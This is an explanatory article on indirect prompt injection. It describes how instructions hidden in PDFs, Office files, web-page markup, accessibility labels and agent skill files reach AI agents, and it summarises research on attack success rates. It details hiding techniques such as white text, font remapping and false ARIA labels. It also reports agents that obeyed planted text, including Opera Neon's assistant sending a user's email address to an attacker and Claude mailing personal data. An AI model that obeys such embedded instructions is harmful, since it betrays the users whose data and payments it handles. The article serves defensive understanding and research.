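# Instructions hidden in files and web pages: how SVG, PDF, image metadata and page markup reach AI agents

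## How does the content of a file or web page reach a model?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around large language models. An attacker writes an instruction into outside content, such as a web page, an email or an invoice, and a model reads it while working for someone else. If the attack succeeds, the model does what the attacker wrote instead of, or in addition to, what its user asked. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described the attack and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that anyone attacking a model would type into it directly.

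The attack works because a model receives its instructions and its data in one context (the text and images it works from), and nothing reliably marks where the instructions stop. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can use a "parameterised" query to keep a user's input in a slot that the database never runs as a command. Language models have no such slot. They predict the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers put delimiters and role labels around untrusted text, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. David C thinks there's a good chance that nobody will ever fix this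 weakness the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

### Three views of one invoice

Suppose a supplier emails a one-page PDF invoice that lists some goods, a total and a bank account. Another line under the total, in white text on the white page, tells any AI system that reads the invoice to report a different bank account. A clerk opens the file, sees nothing odd, and asks an AI assistant to pull out the payment details.

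The *human view* of the invoice is what the clerk sees when opening it normally, which doesn't include the white line. The *extracted view* is the text or structure that software pulls out of the file. Many extractors read the characters and ignore their colour, so the white line comes out as ordinary text, just like the total. The *model input* is the text and images that enter the model's context. It often differs from the extracted view, because a provider may add page images or a summary, or cut the text off after a set number of rows.

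What the attacker needs is a gap between the human view and the model input. If an extractor pulls out the white line and some later step throws it away, the attack fails. If the line reaches the model, it doesn't much matter how it got there. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDFs, describes the attacker's job in the same way: before worrying about defeating the model, get the instruction into a representation that the system reads and the user doesn't look at. (An attacker can also write the instruction in plain black text and trust that nobody reads page nine. Hiding it just makes that bet safer.)

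*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) defines this gap formally. Let V(D) be the set of claims a person can see in document D, and let X_e(D) be the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces. A claim is material if it changes the summary or answer the user gets. Extraction is *sound* if X_e(D) contains no material claim that V(D) lacks or contradicts. It is *complete* if X_e(D) includes every claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task. The white line breaks soundness, and an extractor that lost the total would break completeness. The PDF standard requires neither property. Its designers kept drawing and text extraction separate to support search, copying and accessibility, long before anyone fed PDFs to a language model.

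The difference between what a person sees and what a model receives can do damage even when the file contains no instructions. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) describes a budget spreadsheet whose total cell stores 1,000,000 under a number format that makes Excel show thousands. A person sees $1,000, while widely used extractors return the stored million. Li's number-format attack misled all four chat assistants tested (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and three of four coding agents, in at least nine trials out of ten. Li classes this as misinformation rather than prompt injection, which seems right, but a defence that only looks for instructions can work perfectly and still let the wrong total through.

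### Who the attacker is

The attacker in these studies controls one file, but not the user's request, the model or the software that prepares the file. The file is a PDF in Liu and Ming's study and an Office file in Li's, where the attacker delivers it by email attachment, a shared drive or a website that offers templates. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system. In the invoice case, the attacker could be the supplier or someone posing as the supplier.

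Instructions on a web page may come from the site's owner or from someone who can only post there. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-facing servers, and found instructions from site operators, people who had placed job ads or similar listings, and commenters. Not all of them were attackers. Many site owners wanted to stop AI companies from reusing their text, or to trick bots into revealing themselves. Of the 15,387 instances the researchers confirmed, more than half tried to make the model reading the page produce garbage, about 1,500 tried to improve somebody's reputation, and 13 tried to steal data.

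That last number is only partly reassuring, because a crawl of the public web can't pick up an invoice that an attacker sent to one company. The attacker may want to steal information. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains the risk with the example of an email, supposedly from a vendor, that contains white text instructing the user's agent to forward confidential mail to an outside address. Another motive is to cheat in business. In SecurityWeek's *The Hidden Instructions That Can Hijack AI Agents*, the security firm Bowbridge describes an agent that had to find the cheapest of several supplier quotes but recommended the most expensive, because of an instruction in that quote's metadata. The story is plausible but anecdotal, since Bowbridge doesn't name the model or give the number of trials.

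According to Li, the risk in offices is greatest when the person who inspects the file isn't the one who acts on the model's output. If the clerk approves the invoice on screen and a colleague pays whatever account the assistant reported, they won't compare what they saw, because neither has a reason to.

### Sending the invoice as a file

A *text filter* is a rule or classifier that looks for injected instructions in text only. If it ran on the raw invoice file, its input would be mostly compressed data (a modern Word file, for instance, is a ZIP archive of XML files). So the filter has to run after extraction, and a lot then depends on who runs the extractor.

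Developers' programs send requests to OpenAI's models through its API. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the API extracts a PDF's text, makes an image of each page, and sends both to any model that can process images. The model therefore receives the invoice's white line in the extracted text, even though the line doesn't show in the page image. Developers can use a "detail" setting to choose how finely the API processes the page images, but the API includes the extracted text at every setting.

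This extraction happens inside OpenAI's service, after the developer has handed over the file. OpenAI could filter the text at that point, though its guide mentions no such step. A developer who wants a filter has to run a separate extractor first, and its output may not match OpenAI's. Liu and Ming built 25 kinds of PDF whose extracted text differs from the visible page and ran them through 16 PDF-processing stacks. Which kinds worked depended on the stack, so the developer's filter can approve one text while the model receives another.

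Anthropic's API handles PDFs in nearly the same way. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system turns each page into an image, extracts the page's text, and gives the model both. The model could therefore detect a line that appears in the text but not in the image. But neither company's guide describes a check for this, and the user asked for payment details, so there is no particular reason for the model to compare the two.

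Developers can also lose the page images without realising it. In Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, which offers Claude, the Converse API uses only a PDF's extracted text unless the developer turns on citations. According to Anthropic, a three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens as text alone and 7,000 with page images. If the developer leaves citations off, perhaps because the application doesn't need them, Claude receives the invoice's text, including the white line, but not the image in which that line is invisible.

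Google's Gemini API also processes PDF pages as images, and starting with the Gemini 3 models, it extracts the PDF's embedded text and gives that to the model too. The line of white text can therefore reach the model at all three companies.

Cost is a large part of why products don't send the model only pictures of a document. Li estimates that extracting text is roughly a hundred times cheaper than rendering a document and having a vision model read it, and extracted text is also easier to index and search. Sending only pictures would keep out the white line, because the model would get the same pixels as the clerk. But a product that seems to work from pictures may not always do so. Liu and Ming found one web chat service where the hidden text was absent for short PDFs but reappeared for longer ones, apparently because the service switched to text extraction.

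All seven commercial services that Liu and Ming tested let through hidden or altered text from at least 12 of the study's 25 PDF types, and the worst let it through from 21. The same nominal model could receive different text depending on whether it was used through the company's API, a cloud provider or a web chat page. Liu and Ming conclude that exposure depends mainly on the software that prepares the document, rather than on which model reads it. The planted strings were harmless claims rather than commands, so these figures don't measure how often a model would obey hidden instructions.

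OpenAI's API extracts only the text from Word and PowerPoint files, leaving out embedded images and charts. If the supplier sends the invoice as a Word file and the extractor ignores colour, the model still receives the white line, but this time without a page image in which the line is invisible. As before, the developer's filter runs before the extractor and has no access to its output.

Anthropic's arrangement makes filtering easier. Its API doesn't accept Word or Excel files as documents, so Anthropic's *Files API* tells developers to convert them to plain text and put the result in the message. The white line may well survive that conversion, but the developer can first inspect the exact text that the model will read. The filter may still miss the line, and David C warns against blocking known phrases, since an attacker has endless ways to reword them. For Word files that contain images,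 both companies recommend converting to PDF, which means the invoice is again processed as text plus images, normally with its white text intact.

Developers can also upload a file to Anthropic's code execution tool, where the model writes and runs its own programs to open it. The coding agents in Li's tests read Office files this way. There is no fixed extractor because the model chooses a method as it works, so a filter belongs on the printed output of its programs.

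The content a model receives from an Office file depends heavily on the extractor. Li examined ten widely used extractors and counted 31 places in the file formats where the output of at least one differs from what a person sees. In 19 of these the extractor includes something invisible, and in 12 it omits something visible. Microsoft Office and LibreOffice can display the same file differently, so Li defines what a person sees separately for each program.

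For spreadsheets, OpenAI's API parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary and header information written by a model. If the supplier's invoice is a spreadsheet, a line of white text can get in through the parsed rows only if it is in the first 1,000. If the model that writes the summary reads the white text, it could repeat the instruction in new wording, which a filter on the original text would not check. OpenAI doesn't describe what the summarising model reads, so this is only a possibility.

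### Opening the invoice as a web page

Suppose instead that the supplier publishes the invoice on a customer portal, with the white line still in it, and the clerk sends a *browsing agent* to deal with it. A browsing agent is a model that reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing or calling tools. Software can present the page to the model in four common ways.

| Representation | What enters the model's context | What happens to the white line | What a text filter can read |
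| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | The page's words, without tags or styling | Survives, and looks like every other line | The line, with no sign that it was white |
| HTML | The page's source: tags, attributes, scripts, comments | Survives, sometimes next to the styling that hides it | The line and its markup, among a great deal of code |
| Tree snapshot | A list of page elements with their roles and names | Normally survives, since the list doesn't record colour | The line, as one entry in the list |
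| Screenshot | A picture of the page | Disappears | Nothing, unless other software first reads the words off the picture |

Plain text is the product of *flattening*, which reduces a structured document to its words and discards position, colour and visibility. Google's API does this to any HTML file a developer sends it: the model gets pure text and can't tell what the page looked like. Khodayari and colleagues argue that flattening helps the attacker twice over, since the line gets through and also loses the markup that might have given it away. (In their tests models did obey injected instructions more often in plain text than in the other forms.)

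HTML keeps those clues but is longer. Khodayari and colleagues also tried the raw response, which adds the headers that a web server sends before the page. Browsers don't display headers, so an instruction there is hidden without white text.

A tree snapshot usually comes from the *accessibility tree*, a simplified tree of roles and names that browsers build for screen readers. *Snapshots*, from the documentation for the widely used browser-automation tool Playwright, shows that the model gets one line for each heading, text box or link. Each line contains the element's role, its name and a short reference code that the model uses to choose what to click. The documentation recommends snapshots over screenshots because they use fewer tokens and because a reference code identifies an exact element, whereas a model working from a screenshot has to guess the coordinates.

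An agent that works from screenshots sees roughly what a person sees, so white text on a white background is hidden from it too. Screenshots still aren't safe, because an attacker can manipulate the pixels themselves, and a filter that reads only text won't detect this.

Real agents mix these forms. OpenAI's current guide to computer use offers developers one toolset that works from screenshots and another that reads page text and controls. The sample program for the second returns the page's text with a list of labelled elements. *Claude in Chrome*, an analysis of Anthropic's browser extension by the security firm Zenity Labs, reports that the agent has separate tools for fetching the accessibility tree, the raw page text and a screenshot. On the portal, the agent might take a screenshot of the invoice, which shows exactly what the clerk would see, and then call the page-text tool to copy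 the account number accurately. The white line is in the output of that second call, so a filter can catch it only if it checks that tool's output.

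## How do hidden page elements and accessibility labels reach a browsing agent?

When the clerk's agent opens the supplier's portal, the browser downloads an HTML file and first parses it into the *DOM* (Document Object Model), a tree with a node for every element, every run of text and every comment. Scripts on the page can then add or change nodes, so the DOM may contain text that the downloaded file didn't. Next the browser applies the page's style rules, written in CSS, works out where each element goes, and paints the pixels that make up the human view.

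The browser builds the accessibility tree automatically from the DOM, as *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (2026) explains. Web developers can adjust this tree with ARIA, a set of HTML attributes that describe elements to screen readers. Many sites have gaps in this markup, and *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives this as a reason for agents to combine the tree with screenshots.

The accessibility tree serves people who can't see the page, so it isn't limited to visible content. The browser leaves out elements that the developer has hidden from all users, but it keeps text that is only visually hidden, because developers often put text off-screen for blind users.

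### Which hiding methods survive

The table shows where hidden text normally ends up. The "plain text" column assumes an extractor that collects the page's text and ignores CSS.

| Hiding method | Displayed page | HTML source | Plain text | Accessibility tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Element not displayed (`display:none`) | No | Yes | Yes | No, unless another element takes its name from it |
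| Off-screen, one-pixel or tiny text | Not noticeably | Yes | Yes | Normally yes |
| Background-coloured or fully transparent text | Not noticeably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HTML comment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alt text (an image's text description) | Only if the image fails to load | Yes | No | Yes, as the image's name |
| ARIA label | No | Yes | No | Yes, as the element's name |
| Element marked hidden from screen readers (`aria-hidden`) | Yes, unless something else hides it | Yes | Yes | No |

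Text extractors differ in which hidden elements they include. One standard browser command for getting a page's text omits elements that aren't displayed but keeps transparent and off-screen ones, while another includes all of them.

The last row can also apply in reverse, when a person sees content that the agent misses. Suppose the portal displays a warning that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, but the page's author has hidden it from screen readers. The clerk would see the warning, but an agent that relies on the accessibility tree wouldn't receive it. In Liu and Ming's terms, this breaks completeness rather than soundness.

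Text can be hidden in many ways, so researchers need several checks to find it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) tests each piece of text for visibility, font size, clipping, position and contrast, and separately collects comments, alt text, ARIA labels and page metadata. Khodayari and colleagues also checked whether another element covers the text, and found covered text more often than undisplayed elements.

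Adrian Saxton, who runs a multi-agent system at home, tried several of these methods on a fake council page about bin collections (*Hidden prompts in web content*, 2026). Saxton put six instructions for AI assistants on the page, in a comment, an undisplayed block, white text, an image's alt text, a one-pixel element marked hidden from screen readers, and a visible note. The text extractor dropped the comment and the alt text. The other four instructions reached the model as ordinary page text, although three of them were hidden from people.

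Saxton then asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. All three answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. Saxton checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none. This is one practitioner's test of one page, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks fail, but it does show that a model can receive an instruction without obeying it.

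By the rules in the table, an agent that reads the accessibility tree would receive three of the six instructions: the white text, the alt text and the visible note. The browser would leave the undisplayed block and the one-pixel element out of the tree, but it would include the alt text that Saxton's extractor dropped.

### Transparent text in Opera Neon

In October 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave disclosed a case where the agent did obey hidden instructions. The agent was the AI assistant in Opera Neon, a competitor's browser then in early access, and it could act on the user's behalf. *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a web page with instructions in a fully transparent element. When a user asked the assistant to summarise the page, the browser passed the hidden text to the model with the rest of the page. The assistant then opened the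 user's Opera account page, copied the email address and sent it to the attacker's server.

The user had only asked for a summary. The attack worked because the assistant could open other sites where the user was already logged in, and the researchers warn that it could have taken credit card details from a bank's site the same way.

Brave reported the flaw on October 14. Opera closed the report as "Not Applicable" three days later, then said it had done so by accident, and deployed a fix on October 21. Brave's follow-up test suggested the fix worked. The disclosure demonstrates one complete attack but gives no success rate, and we can't tell from the fix how the assistant would handle other hiding methods.

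### Comments in skill files

HTML comments don't appear in a page's plain text or its accessibility tree, so they are a poor way to reach many browsing agents. They work better when an agent reads raw files. Markdown, a simple formatting language that programmers use for documentation, allows HTML comments, and sites such as GitHub don't display them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found hidden text in 3.4% of 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, nearly all of it in HTML comments. Much hidden text is harmless, since projects often use comments to tell people how to fill in a bug report.

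Agent skills are an especially convenient place for an attacker to put a comment. A skill is a folder with a Markdown file of instructions for doing a task. The agent is supposed to follow the file, and *Agent Skills Enable a New Class* (2025) points out that a defence can't simply look for instructions in it, because the whole file is instructions.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, added a hidden comment to a legitimate skill and asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, to format some code. The comment contained instructions to list environment variables (where programmers often keep passwords), read credential files and send data to an outside address. Neither model proposed any of this with the clean skill, but with the comment added, both produced output that contained at least one of the malicious tool names. The researchers counted a proposed or mentioned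 tool as a success, and no tools were run.

A short system prompt telling the models to treat skills as untrusted stopped both from following the suspicious instructions, which they also pointed out. The researchers also blocked dangerous actions outside the model, but that couldn't have changed which tools the models proposed, so the prompt probably made the difference. The evidence is thin because it covers one task and the paper gives a single yes or no for each model and condition.

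### How an element gets its name

In the accessibility tree, a button's *accessible name* is the text that a screen reader announces for it. Browsers compute this name by a standard set of rules. Slightly simplified, the browser tries these sources in order and stops at the first one that gives it some text:

1. The text of any other elements that the developer has named as this element's label (`aria-labelledby`).
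2. The element's own ARIA label (`aria-label`).
3. The ordinary HTML label, such as an image's alt text or the label of a form field.
4. The words inside the element, for buttons, links and some other roles.
5. A fallback such as the tooltip.

The visible words on a button come fourth, so an ARIA label overrides them. This is useful when a button shows only an "X" and the developer wants a screen reader to announce "Close". But the browser doesn't check that the label is true. The supplier's portal could give a button that reads "Approve payment" the ARIA label "Download PDF". An agent trying to download the invoice would then find a button called "Download PDF" in its snapshot, and clicking it would approve the payment. Some snapshot tools also list the visible words underneath the name, which would give the model a chance to notice the mismatch, but others leave them out.

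The deception is the mismatch between the button's name and what it does. As with Li's budget spreadsheet, a text filter has no injected instruction to find.

The first source in the list also explains the exception in the table. If a visible button takes its label from an undisplayed element, the browser copies that element's text into the button's name, which brings the text back into the accessibility tree.

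Accessibility rules forbid the most obvious version of this trick. One of the checks listed in *Human or LLM?* (2025) requires an accessible name to match or contain the visible label. An agent's developer could run the same check and flag the supplier's button. But it's hard to be strict about all accessibility errors, because they are so common. *Contextual Associations Between Webpage Elements for Web Accessibility* (2026) cites a survey that found detectable failures on 95.9% of the top million home pages. It also notes that people who use a screen reader's list of elements get only each element's accessible name, so the false label would mislead them too.

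*When Agents See Differently* (2026) describes subtler ways to mislead mobile agents than swapping a label, such as placing a similar-sounding entry next to the real one, or showing a message that the user's session has expired to send the agent to a fake login page.

### What researchers have measured for ARIA labels

The most direct measurement comes from *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024), which attacked SeeAct, a browsing agent that works in two stages. In the first stage, the model looks at a screenshot and describes the next action, such as typing the recipient's name. In the second, it uses the page's HTML to choose the element for that action. The researchers added invisible form fields with a message describing them as the right place for the user's information. The message was transparent text in one version and an ARIA label in another. A script sent off whatever the agent typed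 and then removed the false field.

The test used 177 steps from tasks on real websites, run on saved copies of the pages. With GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, the attack succeeded in 45% of trials with transparent text and 44% with an ARIA label, averaged over eight positions on the page. On the other two models, both open, the label succeeded less often than the transparent text, at 22% versus 35% on the larger model and 6% versus 11% on the smaller one.

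In a third version, the researchers copied the real field and put the message in the copy's ARIA label. This attack reached a 70% success rate on GPT-4V when the copy was just above the real field, but only 25% when it was just below. A warning in the system prompt barely changed the results. The researchers suggest the message looked like normal guidance, which seems plausible, since real ARIA labels also tell people what to type and where.

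The screenshot didn't protect the agent from this attack, because the model could correctly decide to enter the recipient's name and then choose the wrong field. It did limit what the attacker could steal. When the researchers tried to get the user's entire request, the fully invisible attack never worked, because the model had already chosen what to type in the first stage. When they made the text faintly visible, the attack succeeded in up to 16% of trials.

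In one test, models asked to summarise web pages did not follow instructions hidden in ARIA labels. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, hid instructions in about 140 pages, choosing one of eight methods at random for each page, and gave the models both the HTML and the visible text. Llama 4 Scout followed the hidden instruction on 41 pages and Gemma 9B on 22. All of these instructions were in metadata tags, comments, transparent text or hidden scripts. Instructions in alt text and undisplayed blocks also failed with both models.

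Each method would have had roughly 17 or 18 pages, so zero successes on two models is meaningful, but only for those models and that task. The paper's abstract lists ARIA labels and alt text among the hidden elements that can manipulate a model's output, but its results don't support this.

*Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) shows that hidden text can steer an agent's clicks without giving it instructions. The researchers built a copy of an Austrian news site and tested agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on it. The agents ignored image banners that had an ARIA role but no button in the page's structure, and clicked banners only after the researchers added button overlays or off-screen text labels. An ARIA role only identifies an element's type, so this result doesn't show that a false ARIA label would fail.

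Some sources make stronger claims about ARIA labels with less evidence. *Accessibility and Safety Intersections in AI Systems* describes tests on twelve agents and claims that those reading the full accessibility tree were "significantly more susceptible" to ARIA-based injection. It doesn't name the agents or give success rates, and the page also advertises commercial services. The mechanism it describes is real, but it gives too little evidence to support the claim about susceptibility.

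### Strings optimised to trigger one action

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (July 2025), Johnson, Pham and Le used a search algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) instead of writing a persuasive sentence. The algorithm finds a *trigger*, a string of tokens that makes a model produce one particular command. The string needn't make sense to a person.

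Their agent used BrowserGym, an open-source framework that puts the page's accessibility tree into a prompt, together with the user's request and a list of possible actions. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replied with a command such as a click on element 142, which BrowserGym carried out. The attacker controls only part of the page, so the researchers split each prompt into the text before the trigger and the text after it. They then searched for the trigger that minimises

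−Σᵢ log p(target command | beforeᵢ + trigger + afterᵢ)

where i runs over prompts with different requests or pages. In words, they looked for one string that makes the attacker's command as likely as possible across all of these prompts. Optimising for many prompts matters because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask.

The researchers chose five real websites and a target command for each. On an online chess site, for example, the command was to refuse the task as cheating, and on a brewery-tour site it was to click a banner advertisement. They optimised each trigger on 25 user requests and tested it on 200. The attack's success rate was at least 83% on every site. The agent was most likely to resist when the request had one obvious action, such as following a particular link.

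They also optimised a single trigger to steal login details across different sites. It worked on seven of the eight login pages used to optimise it. On eleven new pages, it leaked the username or password six times, including three where it leaked both. The attack relies on a malicious browser extension to insert the trigger into login pages. An extension with that much access could usually read the password directly, so the test is better evidence of how well triggers generalise than of a likely crime.

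The paper focuses on the accessibility tree but doesn't compare different ways of hiding the trigger. The researchers say that an attacker could hide it in a link's address, in transparent text or with CSS, but their experiments vary the website and the request. We therefore can't tell from the results whether an ARIA label would work better than any of these methods.

The attack has serious practical limits. GCG needs access to a model's internal calculations, so an attacker can't run it directly on a closed model. Triggers from the five-site test also failed on two other open models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, although earlier work suggests that optimising on several models at once can help. The command also has to fit the agent's software, so a trigger stops working if a redesign gives the advertisement a new element number.

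### Results on newer models

Later studies have succeeded with ordinary sentences. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested two Android agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, with two open models, Gemma4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B. Android has its own accessibility tree, which apps fill in. In one attack, the user asked for a summary of the visible content in a test app. The app displayed harmless text, but an element that existed only in the accessibility tree contained an instruction to open the phone's settings, find the build number and report it.

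In MobileRun, this hidden instruction succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with Gemma4 and 13 of 20 with Qwen3.6. An instruction in a web page's terms and conditions succeeded about as often, in 19 and 12 trials respectively. In Mobile-Use, the hidden instruction succeeded in four of five trials with Gemma4 and two of five with Qwen3.6, though Qwen3.6 took at least one unauthorised step in four of its five trials.

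Adding screenshots to MobileRun made almost no difference to this attack. Gemma4 obeyed in nine of ten trials without screenshots and ten of ten with them, while Qwen3.6 obeyed in seven without and six with. As with the PDF invoice, the model had both views but wasn't asked to compare them. The researchers propose an automatic check for differences between the two, but haven't tested it. With five trials per setting, the exact rates aren't very reliable, but they're far too high to dismiss. The trials also involved Android apps rather than ARIA labels on web pages.

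Syros, Rose and colleagues, in *MUZZLE*, automated the search for attacks on browsing agents. Their 2026 system works in a sandbox of realistic websites and goes through three phases:

1. It runs the target agent on a normal task, records what the agent reads and clicks, and ranks the places where an attacker could leave text.
2. It puts a placeholder in the best place, runs the agent again to see where the placeholder appears in the model's context, and writes an instruction to fit. It tests different wordings on the model alone before using one on the whole agent.
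3. It runs the agent on the altered page and judges the result. If the agent ignored the instruction, MUZZLE rewrites it. If the instruction never reached the model or arrived cut short, MUZZLE tries another place.

The researchers tested agents based on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B on a code repository, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool. They report 44 attacks that achieved the attacker's whole goal, such as deleting accounts, stealing login details or deleting a database table. This figure counts successful runs, not distinct techniques. The paper's tables add up to 100 runs, of which 71 at least diverted the agent, including the 44 that achieved the whole goal. MUZZLE could make several attempts within a run, so 44% isn't the success rate of a single injected instruction.

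The researchers ran MUZZLE's instructions ten more times on each of three goals where it had already succeeded. The instructions worked in 87% of these trials, compared with 20% for a fixed template from earlier work. Choosing these goals favours MUZZLE, but the wording clearly mattered. In a separate test on the code repository, neither a plain instruction nor the template diverted the agent in five runs, while MUZZLE's wording diverted it three times and achieved the whole goal twice.

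These instructions worked best in visible comments and replies, which any user can post, rather than in hidden elements. An attacker who can't edit a site's HTML can't add a transparent block or an ARIA label, but may not need either if the agent's user isn't reading the page. In the most successful forum attack, the instruction sent the agent to a fake login page disguised as a verification step, and the agent entered the user's password there in four of five runs.

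The software around the model also affected the outcome. On the code repository, the agents BrowserUse and Agent-E both ran on GPT-4o, but the attacks fully succeeded in three of 15 runs against BrowserUse and seven of 15 against Agent-E. BrowserUse plans and acts in one loop, and it sometimes returned to the user's task halfway through an attack. Agent-E uses one model to plan and another to operate the browser. The planner receives only a yes or no for each step, so it lacks the information to intervene once an instruction has diverted the model operating the browser.

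## How can a PDF show one text to a person and another to a model?

A PDF page is close to a list of drawing commands, unlike an HTML file, which labels its contents as headings, links and buttons. For the supplier's invoice, the commands might choose a font at 11 points, set the colour to black, move near the bottom of the page and draw the word "Total". A few commands later they might set the colour to white, move down a line and draw the hidden instruction. The viewer runs the commands in order, and a person sees the resulting page.

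A PDF's text commands contain *character codes*, numbers that the viewer looks up in a font to find the shape to draw. A text extractor translates the same codes into a string of characters. It doesn't have to draw anything, so it can do this without working out what colour the text is or whether it's on the page.

### Text that nobody sees

Liu and Ming built 25 kinds of PDF, 11 of which contain text that doesn't appear on the page. They tried each kind on ten programs that can both display a PDF and extract its text, including Adobe Acrobat. They then compared the text each program extracted with the page it displayed.

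| What hides the text | Programs that still extracted it (of 10) |
| --- | --- |
| Colour: white text on a white page | 9 |
| Transparency: fully transparent text | 10 |
| Size: a font size close to zero | 10 |
| Width: letters squeezed until they are too narrow to read | 10 |
| Height: letters flattened to nothing | 9 |
| Rendering mode: a setting that paints no letters | 9 |
| Rendering mode: letters used as a mask for later drawing, not painted | 9 |
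| Clipping: text outside the area where drawing can appear | 8 |
| Covering: a solid shape drawn over the text | 9 |
| Layers: text on a layer that is switched off | 6 |
| Position: text beyond the edge of the page | 3 |

Text beyond the page edge was the only kind of hidden text that most of these programs left out. Simpler tools filter less, and PyPDF and PDFMiner, two open-source extraction libraries, returned hidden text of all 11 kinds.

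Most of these features have ordinary uses, so a program can't treat every invisible character as an attack. Scanning software lays invisible text over the picture of a page so that people can search it, and architects switch the layers of a drawing on and off. Some text is hidden by accident, as when an office tries to redact a name by drawing a black box over it but leaves the name in the file.

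A PDF can also draw the words on a page in any order, since each drawing command gives a position. If an invoice has items on the left and prices on the right, the file may draw the whole left column before the right one. An extractor that follows the file's order returns all the items followed by all the prices, and the model has to infer which price belongs to which item. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (2025) scrambles the order of individual characters. The page looks normal, but software that tries to detect AI-written text extracts jumbled text and classifies it as human writing.

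PDFs can also hold text outside the drawing commands. Annotations, such as comments and sticky notes, are separate objects in the file. Document metadata includes the title, author and keywords, which most people never look at because the viewer puts them in a properties window. Some software passes annotations and metadata to a model, and some doesn't. Liu and Ming's 25 kinds include neither, so their results don't measure how often this happens.

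### Fonts that draw the wrong letter

With fonts, an attacker can leave every character in plain view and still make the extractor return different words.

A font contains a drawing for each character, called a *glyph*, and a table that links character codes to glyphs. Nothing forces the glyph for a code to look like the character that the code normally stands for. In TrueType, a common font format, the viewer finds a glyph by simple addition:

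glyph's position in the font = character code + offset

An attacker can change the offset for "3" in the font file so that it leads to the glyph for "a". The file then contains a 3, but the page shows an a. By altering enough characters this way, the attacker can make the page display a harmless sentence while the character codes in the file spell out an instruction.

The attacker can also leave the glyphs alone and change how the extractor translates codes into characters. A PDF font may include a table called ToUnicode, which lists the character that each code stands for, so that people can search and copy text in fonts with non-standard codes. The extractor uses this table, but the viewer draws the page without it, so a false entry changes the extracted text and has no visible effect. In Liu and Ming's tests, seven of the ten programs returned the false text, as did all six extraction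 tools they tested separately.

A similar trick uses ActualText, an accessibility feature that attaches replacement text to part of a page. In Liu and Ming's example, the page displays "SAFE" and the replacement is "FRAUD". Five of the ten programs returned the replacement, but none of the six extraction tools did, so the attack's success depends on which software the victim uses.

On the supplier's invoice, any of these methods could make the assistant report the attacker's account number while the clerk sees the right one. A search for invisible text wouldn't catch the swap because the invoice contains none, and a text filter would find only an ordinary account number.

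Security researchers knew about this problem well before people started giving PDFs to language models. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) showed that altered fonts could fool the software that conferences use to assign papers to reviewers, which would let an author and a reviewer collude. They also got copied text past the plagiarism checker Turnitin, aiming for a small similarity score because that looks natural. Third, they got Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo to index PDFs under words unrelated to what the pages displayed.

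Those systems matched and counted words but didn't follow instructions, so an attacker could only get a document matched, scored or indexed wrongly. When a language model reads the extracted text, an attacker can use the same mismatch to give it a command.

Liu, Lu and colleagues, who also wrote *PDF Mirage*, proposed a defence in a patent application, *Content masking attacks against information-based services*. Software draws each character in the PDF's own font, runs character recognition on the drawing, and compares the result with the character's code. That check should catch an "a" that is really a 3. It wouldn't catch the invoice's white line, because every letter there has the right shape.

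### Malicious fonts and language models

In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested altered fonts on language models. In their first experiment, a user gave a model a document containing hidden text meant to make it repeat either a company's slogan or a political view. In PDFs, the slogan attack succeeded 70% of the time and the political one 63%. In web pages, the rates were 47% and 20%. The researchers suggest that HTML's markup interfered with the attacks.

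The political attack worked 50% of the time on the first attempt, so the 63% seems to allow for repeated attempts. A single copy of the hidden text worked only 10% of the time, and adding more copies raised the rate to as much as 50%. Text at the top of a document worked better than text at the bottom. The six models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, are all now well out of date. The most capable OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, was the most vulnerable of the six, at 77% and 80%.

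The second experiment tested whether hidden text could make a model leak data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had access to a Gmail account, and the user had mentioned personal details earlier in the chat. The user then uploaded a document with a hidden request to email those details to the attacker. In 60 tests for each type of data, Claude responded to a blunt request by sending names in 50% of tests and phone numbers in 43%, but it never sent social security or credit card numbers. When the user had already asked Claude to send a legitimate email, the rates for names and phone numbers rose to 75% and 70%.

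Disguising the request as something the user might want made it even more effective, and Claude sent social security numbers in 20% of tests and credit card numbers in 30%. The difference between 0 and 18 leaks in 60 tests is far too large to be due to chance, so the paper's statistical model, which finds no significant effect of wording (p = 0.755), is probably unreliable.

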